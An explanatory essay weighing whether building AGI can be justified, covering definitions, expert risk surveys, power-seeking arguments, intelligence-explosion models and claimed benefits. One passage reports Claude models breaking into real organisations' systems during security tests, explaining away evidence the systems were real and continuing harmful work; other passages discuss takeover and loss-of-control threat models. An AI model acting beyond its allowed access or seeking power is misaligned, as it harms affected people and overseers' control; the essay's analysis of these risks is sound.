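# Can building artificial general intelligence be justified, given its risks to human agency and the future?

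## What is being decided, and what would count as a justification?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as capable people do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are trying to build AGI, and many researchers think superintelligence could follow soon after. Supporters hope AGI will cure diseases, create wealth and advance science. Critics fear that it could kill people, take decisions away from humans, weaken independent thought or permanently determine the long-term future. Whether it is permissible to try to build AGI given these risks is an ethical question as well as an engineering one.

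People often mean different things by AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) distinguishes generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Definitions also differ in how much ability they require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is much stricter, requiring an AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

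As of December 2026, some prominent people think AGI has already been achieved. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared in September that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same of his company's model GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. The evidence is mixed. That same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and said that an unreleased model had produced it with GPT-6 Astra helping to check it. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*,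 considered only intellectual tasks done on a computer and judged that a model "almost" matches most experts at most of them.

AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, is not here yet, but it may be close. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, polled in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. That could easily be too late. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when AI would be able to solve a mathematical problem of the Navier–Stokes class. The combined forecast was 27 years, but OpenAI announced its proposed solution after three.

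### Four options

People could build AGI as fast as possible, build it slowly and under conditions, build only limited AI, or never build it.

Some official advice favours building AGI quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report with some alarm, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Building slowly means that developers go ahead only after they have shown certain things, above all that they can control the system they are about to switch on. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) includes one such condition, that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them" (to align a system is to give it the goals its makers intend). It also raises the possibility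 of slowing the whole field.

Limited AI is AI that people keep narrow, or stop from acting on its own, so that they stay in charge. A chess engine is narrow, while a language model that only answers questions does not act on its own. Developers can remove that second limit fairly easily. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how they place the model inside a larger system that carries out its plans automatically and feeds back the results. The nearest political proposal to never building AGI comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), though such a ban could still leave room for AGI.

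AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked them what pace over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, about 35% chose slower than the current pace, 27% the current pace and 38% faster.

Whether a benefit justifies building AGI depends on the alternative. If AGI would cure a disease, that is a reason to build it rather than never build it, but not a reason to choose it over limited AI that would cure the same disease.

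### Required, permitted or only excusable

"Justified" can mean that an act is required, permitted or excused. If throwing the cargo overboard is the only way to save the passengers on a sinking ship, the captain is required to do it. If two harbours are equally safe, the captain is permitted to steer for either. If hijackers force the captain at gunpoint to run the ship aground, doing so still wrongs the passengers, but most people would excuse it.

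People who argue for building AGI make claims at different points on this scale. Someone who holds that each year of delay causes millions of deaths is claiming that building it is required, and so that people who delay it do wrong. A developer who points to a rival may be claiming that building it is permissible, or only that it is excusable, and developers do not always make clear which. The outcome cannot settle whether the decision to build was justified. An attempt at AGI that happened to go well could still have been reckless, just as drunk driving is reckless even when the driver gets home safely.

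Whether building AGI is justified also depends on who is deciding. Suppose five companies could each build AGI, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if any of them does and zero if none does. If four will go ahead regardless, the fifth can't reduce the risk by withdrawing, but all five could eliminate it by withdrawing together. So one developer might have an excuse, perhaps even a permission, to take part in something that humanity as a whole ought not to do. Conversely, humanity might be entitled to build AGI through a process the public had approved, even if no private company were entitled to build it alone. Governments are in between, since a large state can change the rules for its own companies but not for companies elsewhere.

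### Weighing outcomes nobody can be sure of

Much of the argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an operation might have a 90% chance of adding ten years to a patient's life and a 10% chance of killing the patient, who would otherwise have lived another forty years. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 years gained. Tarsney observes that, in the standard theory, maximising an expectation is compatible with any ranking of the final outcomes. Two people who value the outcomes differently can therefore both do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

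Existential catastrophe gets special weight. The term means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would count even if it killed nobody, but a plague that killed half the world would not if the survivors rebuilt over a few centuries.

How bad extinction is depends on whose lives count. Suppose a pill would give everyone alive twenty more healthy years but leave them all sterile, and nobody minds having no children. On the person-affecting view, a choice is judged by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. Taking the pill is good on this view because all of those people gain. On the impersonal view, possible future lives also count, even if they depend on the choice. Taking the pill is then a disaster because it ends human history with the present generation. AGI might present a similar choice,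 offering longer lives to people alive now at some risk to everyone who could come later.

### Four harms, not one

People use "doom" to refer to several different harms. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some mean literal extinction and others mean something wider. Grace and colleagues asked researchers for a single probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so we can't tell how much of that probability was for extinction alone.

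Many people could die without humanity losing its agency or its future. If AI helped a small group make a pathogen that killed one person in ten, the survivors could still govern themselves, think for themselves and rebuild.

Human agency is people's power, individually and together, to make choices that shape their lives and their future. Disempowerment is the loss of that power to AI systems. For example, AI systems might set budgets, decide court cases and run companies so well that officials stop overruling them and eventually cannot. Nobody would have died, and people would still read, argue and reach their own conclusions, but those conclusions would make no difference. If their grandchildren regained the power, the long-term future would also be intact.

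Free thought, or epistemic autonomy, means forming and revising one's beliefs by one's own reasoning. People could lose it by taking their opinions from an AI assistant and no longer checking them, even if they kept every vote and office and their decisions still took effect. This harm is the hardest to distinguish from disempowerment, since a vote based on opinions the voter hasn't examined is arguably not much of a choice. The remedies still differ, because restoring people's authority, as disempowerment requires, would not help those who already have it and need to start thinking for themselves again.

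The long-term future could go wrong without any of this. Suppose the present generation, after free and open debate, sets up AI systems to enforce forever a wasteful rule about how people may use everything beyond Earth. This would be lock-in, a state in which values or institutions can no longer be changed for a very long time. People alive today would lose nothing, and later people would live long lives, think freely and run Earth as they please, but most of what civilisation could have become would be out of reach.

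Experts also take harms other than death seriously. In the 2023 survey, 79% of respondents thought the manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have turned authoritarian by 2040.

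### Why people take the risk seriously

The best-known estimates of the risk of catastrophe come from that 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

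The safest reading of these figures is that many researchers think the danger is real, but that the exact percentages are unreliable. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined because he thought the questions took the existential threat for granted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that four different wordings produced similar results. This addresses concerns about phrasing but does not fully answer Dietterich's objection, because all four wordings mention extinction. A separate group of respondents, asked about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, also gave a median of 10%, double the figure for extinction or disempowerment by any AI route, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one.

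Newer forecasts support the same conclusion. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" meant that AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and "rapid" that it matches or surpasses the best people across cognitive and physical work. The difference between the two figures is therefore roughly the risk that experts think early AGI adds, not only the risk added by haste.

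People close to the work often give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, Axios reports. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Such odds can't be established scientifically, as Axios also points out, and these figures are best read as expressions of strong worry.

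Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take an extreme position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that developers cannot choose what an AI system will end up wanting, because they train it rather than design it piece by piece. In their view, a superintelligence with even slightly alien wants would take the resources people need to live, people would lose the contest, and there would be no second try. Their argument is about superintelligence, so it counts against AGI only to the extent that AGI leads to superintelligence.

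Tarsney separates three premises behind fears of this kind. The first is that capable AI agents will tend to seek power, because it is useful for almost any goal. The second is that developers cannot be confident, before they release a system, that they have trained this tendency out. The third is that a superhuman agent that seeks power would be catastrophic for humanity. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about 51%. To reach 95%, they would need about 98% on each. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the same disaster could come about in many ways, so preventing one achieves little.

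Philosophers have challenged the premise about power most. Tarsney cites J. Dmitri Gallow, who denies that nearly all agents share power as a goal, and David Thorstad, who argues that the existing formal proofs do not support the alarming conclusion. Tarsney himself finds some truth in the premise, but often too little to predict what an agent will do. The exception is an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, as a superintelligence would have.

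Other sceptics doubt that the field is worried at all. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that when some 3,700 researchers were asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and far more named misuse and misinformation. But a person can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety are the least concerned. Learning about safety may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about it.

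Until recently, nearly all of this argument concerned systems that did not exist. In September 2026 Anthropic published "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", on four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic concluded that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they continued with the task when this could do harm. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This behaviour was not power-seeking, so it lends little support to that premise. It gives more support to the premise about confidence before release, because Anthropic's own testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

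## Would AGI be the last invention people need to make?

One of the oldest arguments for building very capable AI is that it would do all further inventing. It comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Today people would call it a superintelligence. His argument goes like this:

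1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers too, and would design still better ones.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

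Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people "need ever make".

Such a machine would, almost by definition, design better machines than people do, but this doesn't mean an intelligence explosion would follow. Suppose the first machine is 10 points more intelligent than its makers, the next adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. Each machine is a better designer than the one before, but none is ever 20 points ahead of people.

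Good's machine is also more capable than AGI, which only has to match capable people. He thought this gap was small. He wrote that if a machine could reach ordinary human ability, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good apparently did not expect people to work out how to control it themselves. But they could trust the machine's instructions only if it were already honest with them, and ensuring its honesty is a large part of controlling it.

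The other is the paper's opening sentence, where Good claims that human survival depends on building the machine early. Barrat thinks Good had in mind problems like the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which only better thinking could solve. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and hoped there would eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations. Humanity got through the Cold War without it, which counts against Good's claim about survival, though perhaps people were just lucky.

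Good later stopped believing that people would remain in charge of an intelligence explosion, though he did not retract any step of his argument for one. In a short autobiography he wrote for a computing award in 1998, he quoted his old opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Barrat quotes the passage from a copy he got from Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton.

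### Need, ability and control

"Last invention" can mean three things. AGI might be the last invention people need to make, because machines would make all the others. It might be the last they are able to make, because they would be dead or powerless, or because machines would get to every new idea first. Or it might be the last they control, because machines would then decide what to invent and how to use the inventions.

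Only the claim that people would no longer need to invent things is plainly a reason to build AGI. Similarly, a good reason to pipe water to a village is that nobody would need to walk to the well any more, though anyone who enjoys the walk could still go. It would be strange to recommend the pipes because they made the walk impossible or let the water company decide who drinks.

Even the claim that AGI would be the last invention people need to make is incomplete. A patient needs a cure, and it matters much less who invents it. So the strength of the argument depends on which inventions AGI would bring and whether people could get them some other way.

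The three also tend to occur together. A machine good enough to make human inventors unnecessary may well leave them with nothing new to find, and Good expected human scientists to "take a back seat". He also expected machines to design all later machines, using principles he did not try to guess. People will find it hard to control a machine whose design they can't follow. In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing also worried that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power.

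AGI could be the last invention people need to make even without an intelligence explosion. If it did all intellectual work as well as capable people, it could take over their inventing and continue at today's pace. An explosion would speed up invention greatly and might produce some inventions that people would never have reached. It would also leave people less time to make sure they stayed in control.

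### Would there be an explosion?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require extraordinary growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

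In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of making progress. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, I, and difficulty stays the same, then dI/dt = kI, which is exponential growth. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls as 1/I. Then dI/dt = kI², and I reaches infinity at a finite date. He supports this assumption with Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, which he treats as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge increase in money and labour kept the doublings going.

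Thorstad thinks this is typical, because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous but the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. And rapid growth often stops. For example, a 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

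These are good reasons not to extend a steep curve forever, but they don't show that AI research will slow down once AI does it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains why using a standard model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and dA/dt = kA^r. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and faster than exponential if r is greater than 1. When AI does the research, r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help (it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work) and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

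With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero keeps growth below exponential. But more efficient AI lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.8, r is 1.3 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 1. Thorstad's figures on drugs and chips suggest that β is above zero, but not that it is above λ.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker than it looks because it depends on how chess strength is measured. He points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. But Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody knows whether intelligence is better measured on a scale like ratings or one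 like odds.

Ord nevertheless doubts that growth could head towards infinity, because each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. The second doubling would take one year, the third six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. But if each new generation of chips always took at least three months to make, speed could double at most four times a year. It would then grow up to sixteenfold each year, which is extremely fast but never infinite.

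Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced human researchers, settle into fast exponential growth, and then level off. Limits of chips, algorithms or training data might make it level off well below perfect intelligence.

Even the tenfold speedup in Thorstad's bottleneck example is not very reassuring. Ord warns that if AI research became ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year. Thorstad would say that slower growth still makes catastrophe harder to argue for, because competitors and governments would have more time to react. That seems right compared with an explosion lasting days or months, but it is less comforting if a government takes three years to pass a law, during which AI would make thirty years of progress.

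### What can AI invent now?

Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, because AI agents do so much of the coding in AI engineering. In September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

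AI's most impressive inventions so far are in mathematics. Besides its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI announced progress in 2026 on long-open questions in fields such as geometry, cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for computers). This is a big change from GPT-5, released in 2025. OpenAI called that model's contributions to science early and said that expert oversight remained essential.

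Solving a long-standing open problem takes inventiveness. But people had chosen these problems and stated them exactly, and mathematicians can check a proof without building anything. In most inventing, someone first has to notice that a problem is worth solving, and the invention has to work in practice, as a new drug has to work in patients. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on tasks without such answers.

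AI also cannot yet do all of a researcher's job, as Hong's tests at Epoch AI showed. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the speed-up comes at the end, when people have very little left to do, so a modest speed-up today is poor evidence against a large one later. The words "nearly all" in the definition of AGI matter for the same reason. If the few tasks AGI couldn't do were essential to inventing, people would still need to invent, and their pace would limit progress.

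### Is general intelligence worth having?

The last-invention argument assumes that more general intelligence would be good. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) challenges this assumption by looking at evolution. It proposes judging intelligence by how long the species that have it survive. If people judged species by their technology instead, they would be choosing a standard that guaranteed humans ranked first.

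By Klotz's measure, intelligence has not achieved much yet. Homo sapiens is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have been around for more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria for roughly three billion. Mass extinctions don't seem to favour clever animals either. After an asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of species died out, and the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Klotz also cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

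Klotz's most important claim is that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species using it. People took about 290,000 years to develop farming, but only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks intelligence creates these threats because the knowledge that lets people cure diseases may also let them create new ones. He concludes that even an AGI with exactly the goals its makers intended could be dangerous in this way.

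Klotz unfairly compares the lifespan of one species with those of whole groups of species. Today's horseshoe crabs are not the same species as those of 450 million years ago. Human ancestry also goes back at least that far, through earlier primates, mammals and fish.

People also want inventions for reasons other than survival. A painkiller can be well worth having even if it doesn't help the species survive. The parents of a child with leukaemia want a cure, and it doesn't help them that bacteria have survived without medicine for three billion years. Klotz accepts that intelligence may have other kinds of value, such as understanding and beauty, but he says the practical case for AGI, that it would solve pressing problems and improve people's lives, is about survival. Good's opening sentence is about survival, but most reasons for wanting new inventions are not.

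We can learn little about general intelligence from the mass extinctions, because no species had it at the time. Unlike the dinosaurs, people can track asteroids, and in 2022 NASA deliberately changed the orbit of a small one. Klotz says the most compelling objection to his view is that intelligence could prevent extinction. He replies that people have so far created extinction risks faster than they have learned to deal with them.

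The evidence for that claim comes from one species, humans, which is not extinct. A single case can show that an intelligent species can become able to destroy itself, but not how often such species do so. Klotz himself calls the evolutionary argument suggestive rather than conclusive, and says it supports a duty of caution rather than a ban.

But his worry about dangerous inventions doesn't depend on evolution. Nuclear weapons were an invention too, and a machine that did all further inventing could invent worse weapons. Whether that would be a disaster depends partly on whether defences kept up. Ord thinks self-improving AI would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. For example, AI might design a new virus in a day and a vaccine against it the next day, but people would still need months to make the vaccine and give it to everyone.

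## What benefits are claimed, and do they require AGI?

The most common argument for building AGI is that it would do an enormous amount of good. It goes like this:

1. AGI would prevent a vast amount of suffering and death.
2. Nothing else would do so comparably soon.
3. The harms of building AGI do not outweigh this benefit.
4. So people may build AGI, or even have a duty to.

The third premise depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whose lives count. But the argument could also fail at an earlier premise. If AGI would do less good than its supporters expect, or if limited AI could do most of the same good, building AGI has less benefit to weigh against the harms.

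### What supporters promise

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most detailed promises in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI more capable than AGI strictly has to be: smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He guesses that it would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. In his forecast, that progress would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150.

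Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives most progress in biology, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. He doubts that AI could make progress a hundred times faster, because cells grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

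Some of his predictions go further than this reasoning supports. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century and by 95% in nearly 150 years. He also says that doubling the lifespan would continue a trend, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But as he acknowledges, most of that increase came from preventing early deaths. If half the people in a village die at birth and the rest live to 80, life expectancy is 40. Saving the babies raises it to 80 without anyone living past 80. Getting to 150 would require slowing ageing itself. Some drugs do this in rats, but none has yet been shown to do it in people.

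Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level of output per person in 5 to 10 years. Annual output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $13,000 in China. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so catching up would take slightly more than ten years, and longer with population growth. The East Asian economies that caught up with rich countries in the late twentieth century grew by about 10% a year.

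Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes similar promises in less detail. In *Three Observations* (2025), he imagined curing all diseases and proposed that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. A few months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. In an earlier essay, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), he wrote that the upside is so great that "we owe it to ourselves, and the future" to work out how to handle the risks.

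### Is slowing AI a form of killing?

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

Most people judge failing to save someone less harshly than killing. Suppose one person keeps $5,000 that would have saved a child's life through a charity, and another poisons a child for $5,000. Both end up with the money, and in both cases a child dies. But the poisoner takes away a life the child would otherwise have had, while the first person leaves the child no worse off than if that person had never existed. A duty to save also demands much more than a duty not to kill. Anyone can avoid killing by leaving other people alone, but if failing to save were murder, buying a new car instead of malaria nets would be murder too, and avoiding murder would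 take nearly all of one's time and money.

Some philosophers think the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. In 1975 James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and just watches. The second man seems as bad as the first. But both men want the boy dead, whereas people who want to slow AI do not want patients to die.

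Andreessen could say that a government that bans AGI not only fails to save people but also stops others from saving them. If a man holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, most people would consider that close to killing. This is a better argument, but it depends on why the man holds the lifeguard back. If the lifeguard's boat has faulty steering and the water is full of children, he may be right to do so. Calling delay murder therefore assumes that AGI is safe enough, which is what the two sides disagree about. Fortune (2023) raised this problem in its response to the manifesto by asking about the lives AI could end. It also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Someone can oppose AGI while supporting a program that finds tumours on scans.

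### Health and growth so far

Nobody can test the promises about AGI directly yet, but companies have been using AI to discover drugs for years. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, which the agency should decide on in early 2027. Its status as an AI drug is disputable, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. At least two earlier candidates failed in trials. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in what it calls the first Phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI.

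Testing a drug takes much longer than designing it, so a company whose AI designed one in an afternoon would still need years to find out whether it worked. Phase I checks the drug's safety in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase II looks for signs that it works, which can take two years, and Phase III compares it with the alternatives in up to 3,000 patients over one to four years. According to the tracker, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third, so about 6% pass all three.

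AI could still help a lot by raising the share of drugs that pass trials. If 30% passed instead of 6%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs, even if each trial took just as long. Amodei also argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any effect. Regulators cleared the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, but COVID was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. To test a drug against ageing, they would have to wait for people to age, unless they found early signs that reliably predicted the result. Amodei thinks finding such signs may be the most important step.

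The economic evidence is also modest. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small largely because most of the equipment is imported. These figures measure the effects of companies building data centres and shareholders feeling richer, rather than what AI does for its users. Both could happen for a while even if the AI were useless. Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

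Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting effects later. Early doubts about a technology can be wrong. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had.

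In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) is more suspicious. He uses "deep hype" to mean promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, which are almost impossible to check now but keep attracting investment. Amodei's predictions partly fit this description. He gives a period of 5 to 10 years, but it starts only when powerful AI arrives, so he can always say it hasn't started yet.

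Other promises were easier to check. In June 2025 Altman said that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could find novel insights, and AI's results in mathematics have since proved him right. A financial motive doesn't make a claim false. A vaccine maker profits from saying its vaccine works, and the vaccine may well work, but people usually want someone else to test it. The most detailed forecasts of AGI's benefits come from people who run companies that are trying to build it, and outsiders can't yet test those forecasts as they would test a vaccine.

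### Who would receive the benefits?

Inventing a cure doesn't ensure that patients get it. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis for decades, but it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. More money for clinics and medicines would save many of these people without any new invention. This counts against the second premise, at least for diseases doctors can already treat.

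Amodei is less confident that the benefits of AI will be widely shared than that AI will produce them. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only with a huge effort by governments, charities and AI companies. He says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. That outcome would also weaken the first premise, because much of the suffering AGI might prevent is in poor countries. An extra $1,000 a year makes much more difference to someone living on $2,000 than to someone living on $75,000.

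Andreessen thinks markets will mostly ensure that the benefits are shared. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. But the estimate doesn't cover how the other 98% is divided. It also comes from technologies that left most people able to sell their labor. If AGI did nearly all intellectual work more cheaply than people, many would lose the income they need to buy what it produced.

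Altman accepts some of these worries. In *Three Observations* he writes that technology doesn't guarantee greater equality, that the balance of power between capital and labour could "easily get messed up", and that land may become much more expensive even as most goods get cheaper. So AGI would not end scarcity altogether. Suppose a family spends half its income on rent and half on everything else. If other prices fell by 80% but rent doubled, its cost of living would rise by 10%, so it would be worse off on the same income.

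OpenAI currently plans to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say that widely shared benefits "will not happen automatically" and that new technologies can concentrate power. A personal AGI could be an excellent doctor or teacher for someone who has neither. It would be less useful as a source of income, because if everyone had an AGI that could keep accounts, a bookkeeper couldn't earn much by offering the services of another one.

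### Could limited AI do the same?

The second premise depends on how much sooner AGI would bring the benefits than limited AI would. Suppose AGI would produce a cure for a disease in 10 years, limited AI in 20, and human researchers without AI in 60. AGI would then bring the cure 50 years sooner than researchers without AI, but only 10 years sooner than limited AI.

The best example of a large benefit from narrow AI is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and that shape largely determines what it does in the body. Working out a single shape in a laboratory could take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the shapes that biologists had already found, and by 2022 it had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024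 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold can't run a company or make plans, so it poses no risk of taking over.

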